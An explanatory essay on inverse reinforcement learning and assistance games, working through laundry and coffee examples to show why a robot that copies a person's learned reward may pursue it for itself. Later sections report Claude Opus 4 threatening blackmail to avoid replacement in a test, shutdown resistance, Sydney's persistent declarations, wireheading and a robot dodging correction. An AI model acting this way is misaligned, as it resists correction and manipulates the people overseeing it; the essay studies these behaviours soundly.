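# Why observing a human's reward differs from serving it: from inverse reinforcement learning to assistance games

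## What inverse reinforcement learning does and what it assumes about the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent tries to maximise the total over time. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it. Researchers have since used IRL to make simulated cars drive in a chosen style and to predict taxi drivers' routes.

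A machine could also use IRL to learn what a person values by watching them, and then act on it. This looks like a natural way to build machines that do what people want, but Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it does not work as it stands, and proposed a game between a human and a robot instead. Their objection depends mainly on what IRL assumes about the person the robot watches.

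### Decisions, rewards and beliefs

Suppose a household has a basket of wet laundry. Each morning somebody can run the tumble dryer, which dries the load that day, or hang it on a rack, which dries it by evening with probability one half and otherwise leaves it wet for the next morning. Getting the load dry is worth 10 points. Running the dryer subtracts θ points for the electricity and the wear on the clothes, and using the rack subtracts nothing.

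This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of decisions that unfold over time. It has states (wet, dry), actions (dryer, rack), transition probabilities that link each state and action to the next state, and a reward function. It also has a discount factor γ, a number below 1 (here 0.9) that shrinks rewards for each day of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so how long the load has already hung doesn't matter. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the largest expected sum of discounted rewards.

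Running the dryer is worth 10 − θ. Hanging the load up every morning until it dries is worth V, where V = 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × V, so V is about 9.09. A household with θ = 2 should use the rack (9.09 against 8), and a household with θ = 0 should use the dryer (10 against 9.09).

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops the MDP's assumption that the agent always sees the state. Suppose the clothes are too thick for the agent to tell by looking whether they have dried through. It can feel a sleeve, which feels dry 90% of the time when the load is dry and 30% of the time when it is not. The agent acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. Suppose that after one day on the rack, it believes there is a 50% chance that the load is dry. If the sleeve feels dry, that probability rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%.

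Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the general method for updating a belief about the state. The old belief is carried forward through the transition probabilities, each state is weighted by how likely the new observation is in that state, and the result is rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. By a classic result, this belief is all the information about the past that an optimal policy needs. Several methods solve MDPs in polynomial time, but POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for problems in that class.

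The hidden quantity can also be θ. A robot new to the house does not know how much the people there mind running the dryer, and it can hold a belief about that just as it can about the sleeve.

### Running the problem backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. The IRL learner typically knows the states, the actions and the transition probabilities, and sees what the agent does. Ng and Russell wanted to use IRL to acquire a skill from somebody who has it and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

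Many rewards fit the same behaviour. A learner who sees the household hang up its laundry can conclude only that θ is above 0.91, because values of 1, 2 and 50 all lead to the same conduct. The simplest case is a reward of zero for everything, which fits any behaviour because every policy earns the same and is therefore optimal.

Ng and Russell's condition for a reward to fit makes this easy to check. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* states it for a policy that takes action a₁ in every state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

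(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

R lists the rewards of the states, I is the identity matrix, and P_a contains the transition probabilities under action a. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to an agent that follows its policy. So the inequality requires a₁ to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action. If R = 0, the left side is zero and the inequality holds.

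Ng and Russell choose among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour by preferring one that makes the observed action beat the next best action by a wide margin, and they add a penalty on large rewards. A computer can quickly solve the resulting linear programme, but these criteria only break ties and add no evidence about what the household wants.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change any decision. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that the optimal policy also stays the same if one gives every state an arbitrary "potential" and adds the difference in potential to the reward for each move between states. Any other change may lead to worse policies, unless one assumes more about the environment.

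Mistaking θ = 2 for θ = 50 is the harmful kind of change. In a damp week, when the rack dries the load with probability one quarter, hanging the load up is worth only 7.69, so a household with θ = 2 switches to the dryer. A robot that had inferred θ = 50 would keep using the rack.

A learner who sees the household switch in the damp week can conclude that θ is below 2.31, and the two weeks together place it between 0.91 and 2.31. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show more generally how observing behaviour under different conditions can identify a reward. They credit Russell with the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. But they prove that for agents with entropy regularisation, whose objective includes a bonus for keeping their choices somewhat random, demonstrations of the same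 reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant.

### The demonstrator as an expert

All of these inferences assume that the household does what is best by its own standards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the "demonstration-by-expert" assumption. An expert demonstration is the behaviour that would earn the human the most reward if no robot were learning from it. This definition requires both competence, meaning that the person makes no mistakes, and isolation, meaning that the person chooses each action only for its effect on the laundry, without considering what an onlooker might learn from it. Someone who hangs up a load slowly to show a new robot where the pegs go makes no mistake but still breaks the assumption.

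Most later work relaxes the competence part. Under noisy rationality, better actions are more likely but mistakes occur. The usual formula is the Boltzmann distribution,

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; θ)),

where Q(s, a; θ) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally for θ from then on. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the choices approach those of a perfect expert.

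Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, θ = 0 and θ = 2, and finds them equally likely. One morning it sees the household use the rack. With β = 1 the figures are these:

| Candidate | Value of dryer | Value of rack | Probability of choosing the rack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θ = 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.38 |
| θ = 2 | 8 | 9.09 | 0.75 |

The rack is worth 9.5 when θ = 0 because that household would run the dryer the next morning if the load were still wet. Bayes' rule gives θ = 2 a probability of 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.38), or about 66%. A second load on the rack raises this to about 80%.

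The answer depends heavily on β. At β = 5, the first load raises the belief to 93%, while at β = 0 it stays at 50% however long the robot watches. A robot that assumes perfect expertise jumps to 100% after one morning, and if the household then runs the dryer in the same weather, neither candidate reward fits both observations. β is part of the robot's human model, which is its assumption about how the human's actions depend on the human's reward. In this example, the robot assumes a value of β from the start and does not learn it from the laundry.

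*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this approach, which combines prior knowledge with the expert's actions to produce a probability distribution over reward functions. It handles the ambiguity by keeping all the candidate reward functions instead of choosing one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the exponential rule to whole paths instead of single actions. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first stretch of road, the path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model splits the probability equally at the first junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each, even though the driver has no reason to prefer any of them.

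Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the path model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. So a noisy human model can describe real people reasonably well, at least where they have strong habits and a clear destination. The drivers were also working, with little reason to drive for the benefit of a learning algorithm, so isolation was a fair assumption.

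Modeling the demonstrator as noisy does not relax the assumption that it acts in isolation. A household with β = 1 sometimes reaches for the wrong appliance, but these errors are accidental and equally likely whether or not a robot is in the room. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the noisy models as variations of demonstration by an expert.

### Apprenticeship learning and the empty driver's seat

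Often the designer just wants a machine that can do the task and has no interest in the reward itself. In apprenticeship learning, the machine learns a task from someone's demonstrations and then does it on its own. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their main example. They wrote that they could both drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for "driving well", because they would have to put exact weights on following distance, speed, choice of lane and much else.

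Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s). A feature might be whether the car is in the right lane, or whether it has just hit something. The weights w are unknown. For any policy π, one can add up how much of each feature it produces over time, with discounting:

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)].

Abbeel and Ng call this list of totals the policy's feature expectations. Because the reward is linear, the value of the policy is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever the weights are. If the learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, its reward falls short of the expert's by at most ε, for any weights whose absolute values sum to no more than 1. Matching the expert's totals in this way is called feature matching, and it avoids the ambiguity of IRL because the learner doesn't need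 to know which reward is the true one.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy, then repeats a loop. In each round, it looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin. If the margin is below ε, it stops. Otherwise it uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. When the loop ends, a designer can pick a policy from the list by hand, or the machine can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, but they state that it may never recover the expert's reward function.

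One of the researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced the character of every one. In the "nice" style, which puts avoiding collisions first, the collision feature averaged 0.0000 for the human and 0.0001 for the learned policy. In the "nasty" style, in which the driver hits as many cars as possible, the figures were 0.117 and 0.133, and the learned weight on collisions was positive.

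The nasty car shows how completely this setup transfers the demonstrator's aims to the machine. The designer wants this when the demonstrator is worth copying. The person drives for two minutes, then the machine drives the same car on the same road. Its own reward should penalize collisions and favor the right lane, because nobody else is driving. The features make this transfer easier because they describe lanes and gaps between cars and leave out who is driving. Abbeel and Ng remark in a footnote that a driver's "true" reward is perhaps "personal happiness", which they set aside as too hard to express in terms of the simulator's states. A reward based on happiness would have required someone to decide whose happiness the car should pursue.

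In much of robotics, the robot takes over a task from the expert who demonstrated it. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) describe imitation learning, which includes apprenticeship learning, as a way of transferring skills from humans to robots. Their examples include helicopter aerobatics and surgical knot-tying. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) note that another agent can use a learned reward unchanged if it shares the demonstrator's environment and goals. A robot built to replace the demonstrator meets this condition.

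In some uses of IRL, the demonstrator keeps doing the task. Ziebart and colleagues suggest warning drivers about traffic on the route they are likely to take, without asking them where they are going. The system uses the learned reward to predict what the driver will do, but its own task of giving useful warnings comes from the designer.

A household robot is closer to the traffic warnings than to the driving simulator, because the people whose habits it studied still live in the house and it is there to help them. Some of what it learns will be specific to them. A robot that learns that somebody wants coffee in the morning, for example, should not adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. The state of the laundry now depends on both the person's and the robot's actions, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the situation as a two-player game. It is also doubtful that people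 will act as if they were alone, because those who know that a robot is learning from them can slow down, point things out or answer its questions. And the robot can run the dryer before it has a good estimate of θ, in which case the household bears the consequences of a wrong guess.

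## The coffee objection: when a learned reward becomes the robot's own

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) use coffee to illustrate the first of two flaws in relying on IRL to make a robot helpful. A robot can use IRL to learn from people's morning behavior that they want coffee. If it then adopts their reward function as its own, it will want coffee too, which doesn't help them. The paper covers this flaw in only a few sentences, calling it obvious and easily fixed by giving the robot the fixed objective of earning reward for the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are more interested in the second flaw, which is that a robot that only watches gives people no chance to teach it.

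Seven years later Russell was using the same example to warn about language models.

### From breakfast story to warning

Russell told the coffee story before he raised the objection. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he was asked where a machine could get human values, and he offered IRL as one answer. He described a domestic robot that sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind up some brown round things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and end up happy. The robot should learn from this that having coffee is part of what the human values in the morning. Russell did not discuss whether the robot or its owner should get the coffee.

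In his slides for a 2016 workshop, *AI: The Story So Far*, Russell presented IRL and then the two-player game. The advantages he listed for the game were that the robot has a reason to ask questions and the human has a reason to teach. He mentioned coffee only in a separate argument, against the claim that machines will be safe as long as nobody gives them human goals like self-preservation. He replied that it is hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead. A robot with almost any task has a reason to stay switched on, even if it has no wish to survive. So a machine could protect itself because it copied that wish from people, or because it has a job to finish.

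For some years, the objection was mentioned only briefly or left out. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, reduced it to an aside when reporting Russell's account, in which the robot learns that coffee is important, "not to itself, of course", and makes some for the person without being asked. Russell (2017), in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, again introduced the game through questions and teaching alone. A survey, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), illustrated the flaw with a robot that learns to drink coffee instead of making it. Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, distinguished the game from ordinary IRL in a single line, which says that the human and robot are in the same environment.

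Hadfield-Menell also played it down. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), he said that a robot that naively optimised the reward behind someone's morning routine would wash its own face and then try to drink coffee. He called the correction "kind of a minor tweak" that nobody would worry about, but he thought it pointed to a deeper issue, the assumption that people act in isolation.

In his lecture *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, Russell (2023) gave the example a much larger role. He distinguished common goals, where everyone is happy no matter who achieves them, from indexical goals, which refer to whoever holds them. Painting a wall and mitigating climate change are common goals. Drinking coffee is an indexical goal, since Russell is not happy if the robot drinks it, and so is becoming ruler of the universe. He said a system that learns indexical goals from people becomes "arbitrarily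 bad" as it gets more capable.

The same flaw persisted as the machines changed. In 2016 Russell and his co-authors had in mind a robot whose engineers write down an objective and can specify whom that objective is for. Nobody writes down an objective of that kind for a language model while it learns to imitate human text.

### One portion left

Suppose a woman lives alone. Every morning she can brew a cup of coffee and drink it, or go without. A cup is worth 2 points to her and going without is worth 0. A robot that has not yet moved in studies a record of her mornings and considers three reward functions:

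- "the one acting drinks" gives 2 points when whichever agent is maximising the reward drinks a cup;
- "this human drinks" gives 2 points when she does;
- "someone drinks" gives 2 points when anybody does.

In the record, this human is always the one acting and is the only person in the house. The three functions therefore assign the same value as one another to each action she took or could have taken. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, each predicts that she will brew coffee with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%. If the robot starts with a third of its belief on each function, its beliefs stay there however many mornings it observes, whether or not she brews coffee.

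This ambiguity is harder to remove than the one about the laundry, which a damp week reduced. Changing the weather, the kettle or the price of beans doesn't distinguish the coffee rewards, because they are the same function in every world with only one person.

Now the robot moves in. It can brew, carry and, for the sake of the example, drink. There is one portion left in the tin, and the woman is leaving in five minutes and has no time to make it herself. Each reward gives the robot these points:

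| Reward the robot maximises | Brews and drinks it | Brews and serves it | Leaves the tin alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The one acting drinks" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "This human drinks" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "Someone drinks" | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With "the one acting drinks", the robot takes the last cup. With "this human drinks", it serves her. With "someone drinks" it is indifferent, so any small cost of serving, such as the walk to the hall, is enough to make it drink the coffee itself. (Robots have no use for coffee, of course. The last charged battery in the house would do just as well.)

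Bayesian IRL keeps all the candidates, but this does not help the robot here. If the robot gives each candidate a probability of one third, drinking the coffee is worth (2 + 0 + 2) / 3 and serving it is worth (0 + 2 + 2) / 3, both of which equal 1.33.

More varied observations would help the robot a little. Suppose a housemate was staying and one morning there was only enough coffee for one. If the woman drank it herself, that would be evidence against "someone drinks", because under that reward she would have been just as happy to give it to the housemate. If the robot uses the same noisy model and she could also have left the coffee in the tin, its belief in "someone drinks" falls from 33% to about 23%.

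But nothing she does can separate "the one acting drinks" from "this human drinks", whoever else is in the house, because whenever she acts, she is the one acting. For her they are the same preference, and they differ only when another agent adopts the formula and puts itself in her place. Watching the housemate grab the last cup would show the robot what the housemate wants, but not whose cup it should care about. The robot's designer has to specify that.

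### How far the objection reaches

The problem disappears if the woman wants a wall painted instead of a cup of coffee. The reward for a painted wall is the same whoever paints it, so a robot that adopts her goal paints the wall and she gets what she wanted. The objection therefore applies to indexical goals but not to common ones.

Real goals can be partly common and partly indexical. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Russell imagined a machine that refuses to tie someone's shoelaces, as parents eventually do, because people need to keep their own abilities. Having the laces tied is a common goal, but "I can tie my own laces" is indexical, and a robot that had learned only the first would tie them every morning. So a robot can also make the opposite mistake of treating a personal goal as one that anybody may fulfil.

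The objection also fails when the robot takes the demonstrator's place. For Abbeel and Ng's simulated car, it was correct to read the reward as belonging to "the one acting", which is probably why researchers working on apprenticeship learning didn't need to ask whom a reward was for.

The trouble starts when a learned reward is applied in a setting with more agents. Arora and Doshi point out that a reward function usually survives a change of environment better than a policy does. A little more noise in the outcomes of actions can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies. If the learner's environment contains new states, they expect the reward function will only need extending to cover them. The kitchen with a robot in it is such a state, but the woman's record supports three different extensions.

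A robot that concludes "she is trying to get herself coffee" has solved the IRL problem correctly. It goes wrong afterwards, when it uses the learned reward in its own planner, so the coffee objection may not be an objection to IRL itself.

The usual notation makes this mistake easy to make. The reward R(s, a) includes only one action, so if R(s, drink) = 2, a robot that maximises R will drink. In Filan's interview, Hadfield-Menell identifies the same fault, saying that researchers typically formulate IRL from the person's perspective. The game he and his co-authors proposed instead uses R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which lists the human's action and the robot's separately. An engineer can then give 2 points when aᴴ is drinking and no points for the robot's drinking.

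Treating the human's and the robot's actions separately does not require a new method of inference. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) uses standard Bayesian IRL to update the robot's belief about what the person wants after the robot has watched a whole trajectory. It changes only how the robot uses that belief, arguing that a collaborative robot should optimise for whatever the person wants.

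The kitchen example supports this reading. If the designer fixes the robot's objective as the woman's reward, that rules out "the one acting drinks" before the robot sees any data. If the robot considers the two remaining candidates equally likely, serving is worth 2 and drinking is worth 1, so it serves her. The coffee objection is therefore sound against copying a learned reward into a robot that works alongside the person it learned from, but it gives no reason to stop using IRL to find out what that person wants.

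### Language models as imitators

This defence requires a reward function that a designer can edit. An imitator has none, because it learns what to do directly from what people did.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of human text. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, treats this as imitation learning, since each word a person writes is a decision and the model learns to make the same decisions. People choose their words in pursuit of larger goals, such as selling a product, winning public office or getting someone to marry them. Russell thinks it reasonable to expect that models learn these goals as "modes", much as they learn separate languages from mixed text, and that something in a conversation activates one of them. Because the text comes from millions of people, the goals may conflict, and the same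 model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

Imitation favours the reading in which whoever acts drinks the coffee. A model that learns to write as people do learns to write "I want" where they would, with itself as the speaker. Russell accepts that a model may appropriately pursue human-like goals on behalf of humans, but he objects to it pursuing them on its own behalf. He thinks almost any personal goal would be a problem in a machine.

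Russell's example is Sydney, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that Microsoft built into its Bing search engine. In a long conversation in February 2023, Sydney told the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes and programming languages, but Sydney kept returning to love. This persistence is interesting because a system that merely continued the latest topic would have gone on talking about rakes. But this is only one conversation, and a model can also keep up a romantic scene because its training data contains many such scenes. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, prepared for a Senate forum that December, Russell (2023) wrote that nobody knows what internal goals these models have acquired, and that models trained to imitate humans "may absorb all-too-human goals".

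Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, are much less worried that imitation learning will cause human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans with such control would accept extinction. A model that seized control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well, so it probably won't do this.

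They also rebut six arguments for the opposite conclusion, most of which involve some part of the model acquiring its own aims and hijacking the model's behaviour. Russell's argument is not among the six. It doesn't depend on hijacking, because in his account the model imitates successfully and the danger comes from what it has copied.

Cohen and Hutter's opening argument does bear on his. A model that picks up ambition from people should pick it up on a human scale. They describe human reasoning from ends to means as "a bit lazy, pretty high quality", and they expect a good predictor to reproduce that. Nothing in the training data would lead it to substitute a perfect plan that uses every available resource, because no human in the data ever acted on one.

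Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the two sides have different outcomes in mind. People do commit fraud and blackmail and make unwanted declarations of love, so a perfect imitator could do all of these without contradicting Cohen and Hutter. The real conflict is over Russell's claim that indexical goals become arbitrarily bad as systems grow more capable. A pure imitator should stay close to the abilities of the people it imitates. But developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which can push them beyond what people do, and Cohen and Hutter agree that some kinds of AI are worth worrying about. If a model picked up a selfish goal from text and kept it through that later training, their argument would no longer apply to it.

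### Signs of borrowed goals in 2025 and 2026

The best-known case is a test by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most of the scenarios, the model threatened to reveal the affair. The testers had deliberately left it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, and had prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. The test shows that the model could behave this way, but it is weak evidence of how often it would in ordinary use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from across the industry sometimes acted just as badly in fictional dilemmas.

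According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic later said it believes the model originally picked up the behaviour from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* also quotes a statement that Anthropic's post-training, the stage after the model has learned from raw text, was making the behaviour neither worse nor better.

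This is close to Russell's explanation, but the goal has a different source. Russell expected models to absorb what human writers want for themselves, while on Anthropic's account, Claude absorbed what human writers imagine that machines want. A developer can outweigh stories about scheming computers with other stories, but nobody can remove every text in which a person wants something.

Cohen and Hutter had considered a version of this idea, which they attribute to the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a model comes to treat its own past outputs as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and then continues the story to its violent end. They answered that this is unlikely unless someone sets it up deliberately, and that a human author cannot write a plan for taking over the world that would work. But Anthropic's testers did set up a story. Even if Cohen and Hutter are right about takeover,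 human authors know how to write blackmail, so their second answer gives no reassurance about it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, provide stronger evidence about causes because they varied the training text. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on different amounts of writing about AI that behaves well or badly. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them. The models are small by current standards, but the experiment makes Anthropic's diagnosis more believable.

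It does not test Russell's original claim, because the documents were about AI systems, not people who want money or a spouse. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) is weak evidence against a straightforward transfer of human goals, because a learning task is very different from ambition or romance.

Whatever the model took from its reading, later training could also stop the blackmail in these tests. Euronews reports that, according to Anthropic, later Claude models never did it. The company found that training on demonstrations of aligned behaviour was not enough, and Gulf News quotes it as saying that the best interventions taught Claude to understand why misaligned behaviour is wrong.

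*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains self-preservation without a borrowed goal. If developers train a system to pursue goals competently and give it enough awareness of its situation and access to tools, it may protect itself as a side effect. Russell made the same point earlier in his remark about fetching the coffee. Researchers at Palisade, one of three groups whose experiments the paper discusses, suggested that reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding may be part of the cause. None of the three groups claims that current models have a stake in their own existence.

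Self-preservation is therefore poor evidence of a selfish goal. Russell told 80,000 Hours that a machine should preserve itself only because its existence benefits humans. A robot with that motive may resist shutdown if it is sure that its owner needs coffee and that nobody else will bring it. To tell the motives apart, one has to offer the robot a replacement that would serve the owner equally well. A robot that maximises "this human drinks" has no reason to resist the replacement, but one that maximises "the one acting drinks" does, because it would no longer get to drink the coffee itself.

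## The view that observation is enough once the robot's objective is to serve the human

On this view, a designer needs only the fix that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested for the coffee objection, and the robot can keep learning by watching alone. The design is older than their 2016 paper. Both the design and most of the doubts about it come from writers who were thinking about machines far more capable than a household robot.

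### One objective and a changing estimate

Let b(θ) be the probability that the robot gives to each value of the reward parameter θ. The robot picks the action aᴿ that maximises

Σ b(θ) R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ),

where the sum runs over all values of θ. R is the human's reward, and it stays the same function throughout. Only b changes as the robot watches. (Where an action has later consequences, its long-run value takes the place of R.)

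In the coffee tin example, the robot might not know whether the woman still drinks coffee. A cup is worth 2 points to her if she does, but −3 if she has given up caffeine, because she would be too polite to leave it and would lose sleep. If the robot finds these equally likely, serving has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so it leaves the tin alone. If it then watches her brew a cup for herself, and assumes noisy rationality with β = 1, its belief that she wants coffee rises to 95% and the expected value of serving rises to about 1.7. If it watches her go without, the belief falls to 11% and the expected value falls to about −2.4.

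Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once no more evidence will arrive, the robot's best policy is to act as if the average θ under its belief were the true one. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples, and the robot takes this to mean that θ is somewhere below one third. The average is one sixth, so 90 staples are worth 75 and the mixed batch is worth 50. If she had made one of each, the average would be one half, so the mixed batch would be worth 50 and 90 of either kind would be worth 45.

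The same result is the best argument for leaving the robot as an observer. Suppose the person acts first, as if no robot were learning from her, and the robot acts alone afterwards. Then the robot's best response, the policy that gets her the most reward given how she behaves, is to run IRL on what she did and act on the average θ. A designer who works from recordings of people's everyday activities can treat their behaviour as fixed, because it has already happened.

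### Dewey's value learner and Bostrom's envelope

Daniel Dewey described a machine of this kind in 2011, in a paper called *Learning What to Value*. According to *value learners and wireheading*, the machine has a probability distribution over utility functions, which score outcomes much as reward functions do, and a rule for updating it from everything the machine has observed and done. It values an action a at

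Σ P(h | a) Σ P(U | h) U(h).

The outer sum runs over the complete histories h that might follow, each weighted by its probability. The inner sum averages a history's score under every candidate U, weighting each candidate by how likely it will look at the end of that history.

It matters a great deal that the weights come from the end of the history. In a post on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a robot that has to deliver an item from a store. It is 60% sure that the user wants the item at home and 40% sure that the user wants it at the office. Delivering to the right place is worth 1 and delivering to the wrong place is worth 0. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user will tell the robot if home is wrong.

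Suppose the robot maximises the reward function that looks most likely now, which favours home. An undisturbed trip home is then worth 1, while the trip past the restaurant is worth 0.6, because there is a 40% chance that the user will redirect the robot to the office. So the robot takes a detour to avoid being corrected. Dewey's formula reverses the ranking. The undisturbed trip is worth 0.6, since home may be wrong, and the trip past the restaurant is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. This robot would take a detour to find the user even if it reduced the reward by as much as 0.4.

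That is good behaviour, but it is a problem for the view that observation is enough. The objective that was supposed to let the robot only observe gives it a reason to ask. If its designer allows it only to watch, the user loses the 0.4.

Nick Bostrom took up Dewey's proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014). As Petersen (2020) recounts in *Machines learning values*, Bostrom's machine might be 3% confident in one utility function and 17% confident in another, and it acts on the average of all the candidates, weighted by its confidence in each. It judges them against a fixed "value criterion", such as maximising whatever values Bostrom has described in a certain envelope. The machine can study Bostrom to guess what he would have written, and it has little reason to harm people in the meantime, because the values he described probably forbid it. Bostrom writes that learning "changes only the AI's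 beliefs about the goal".

This arrangement also removes one incentive to deceive people. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, gives the example of an owner who keeps describing certain actions as "friendly". A reinforcement learner might adopt the goal of hearing the word as often as possible. A value learner treats the word as evidence about a different goal. Tricking the owner into saying it more often would not help the machine achieve that goal, because the trick makes the word less reliable evidence.

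Bostrom himself calls the proposal "wildly computationally intractable". Hadfield-Menell told Filan that existing methods of Bayesian inference cannot keep track of the kinds of uncertainty that a dangerously capable system would need. He also said that just designing a present-day system as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce the existential risk.

### Whether such a machine learns values at all

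Petersen, a philosopher, raises a more basic doubt about whether a machine can learn a final goal, meaning something it seeks for its own sake. To learn something is to correct it against a standard of success. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen only because queens help to win games, and it will give the queen up when that wins. Winning is its final goal, and it has no further standard against which to correct that goal. If a machine does revise a supposedly final goal, the standard it uses was its real final goal all along. On this argument, Bostrom's machine already has the value criterion as its final goal, so it never learns one.

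Petersen answers that a goal can be fixed but vague enough to leave something to learn. Ebenezer Scrooge, for example, hoards money and later spreads good cheer. We can say that he acquired a new final value, or that he had always wanted to be happy and found out what that involved. Moral philosophers called specificationists hold that part of practical reasoning is filling in ends that start out too abstract. Petersen is willing to call this learning a final value, and he counts IRL as an example.

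The objection matters little for the household robot. The robot doesn't need to acquire a new final goal, and the repair works only if it never does. But Petersen's argument also implies that the outcome depends entirely on how the designer defines "her reward". The robot corrects all its other estimates against that definition, so it has no way to correct the definition itself.

Petersen also expects trouble from any machine that adjusts its goals based on how the world seems to be. Such a machine's expected score is higher if it settles on goals that are easy to satisfy. He calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, and compares it to deciding that the grapes out of reach were probably sour.

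### Getting the objective to refer to her

A robot has only its sensors to go on, even though an equation can refer directly to the human's reward. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses this difficulty, starting with a reinforcement learner whose programmers press a button whenever they like what it does. Seizing the button yields more reward than pleasing the programmers, so a capable learner will try to seize it, which is called wireheading. If the programmers hide the button inside the machine, in a box that defends itself, the machine still has an incentive to take control of the box.

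The incentive goes away if the machine scores the predicted outcome of each plan with its current utility function, because that function gives a poor score to any plan to corrupt it. Demski and Garrabrant credit Dewey with this design, and Demski's post *Stable Pointers to Value II* counts the 2016 game as an instance of it. A kitchen robot that earns points for hearing "thank you" would do well to play itself a recording, but a robot that scores plans by its estimate of the woman's reward would have no reason to, because the recording does nothing for her.

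The designer still has to specify what the robot should estimate. Demski's post describes a hypothetical machine that learns what it is to build a bridge from examples that people have labelled. The machine might learn the intended concept, or it might learn "whatever these people labelled as building a bridge". The second hypothesis always fits the examples at least as well, and it fits better where a labeller made a mistake. More examples do not help, because ruling it out would require someone to give the same scene two opposite labels. Demski suggests having people judge the machine's hypotheses directly, for instance by classifying imaginary scenes in which nobody is there to label anything. The machine would then have to explain its concepts in terms people can follow.

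IRL learns from actions instead of labels, but it has a similar problem. Somebody has to tell the robot which of the moving shapes on its camera is the woman, and which of her movements are choices. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that reasonably accurate object recognition is enough, because a machine that optimises hard will search for the cases where the recogniser fails.

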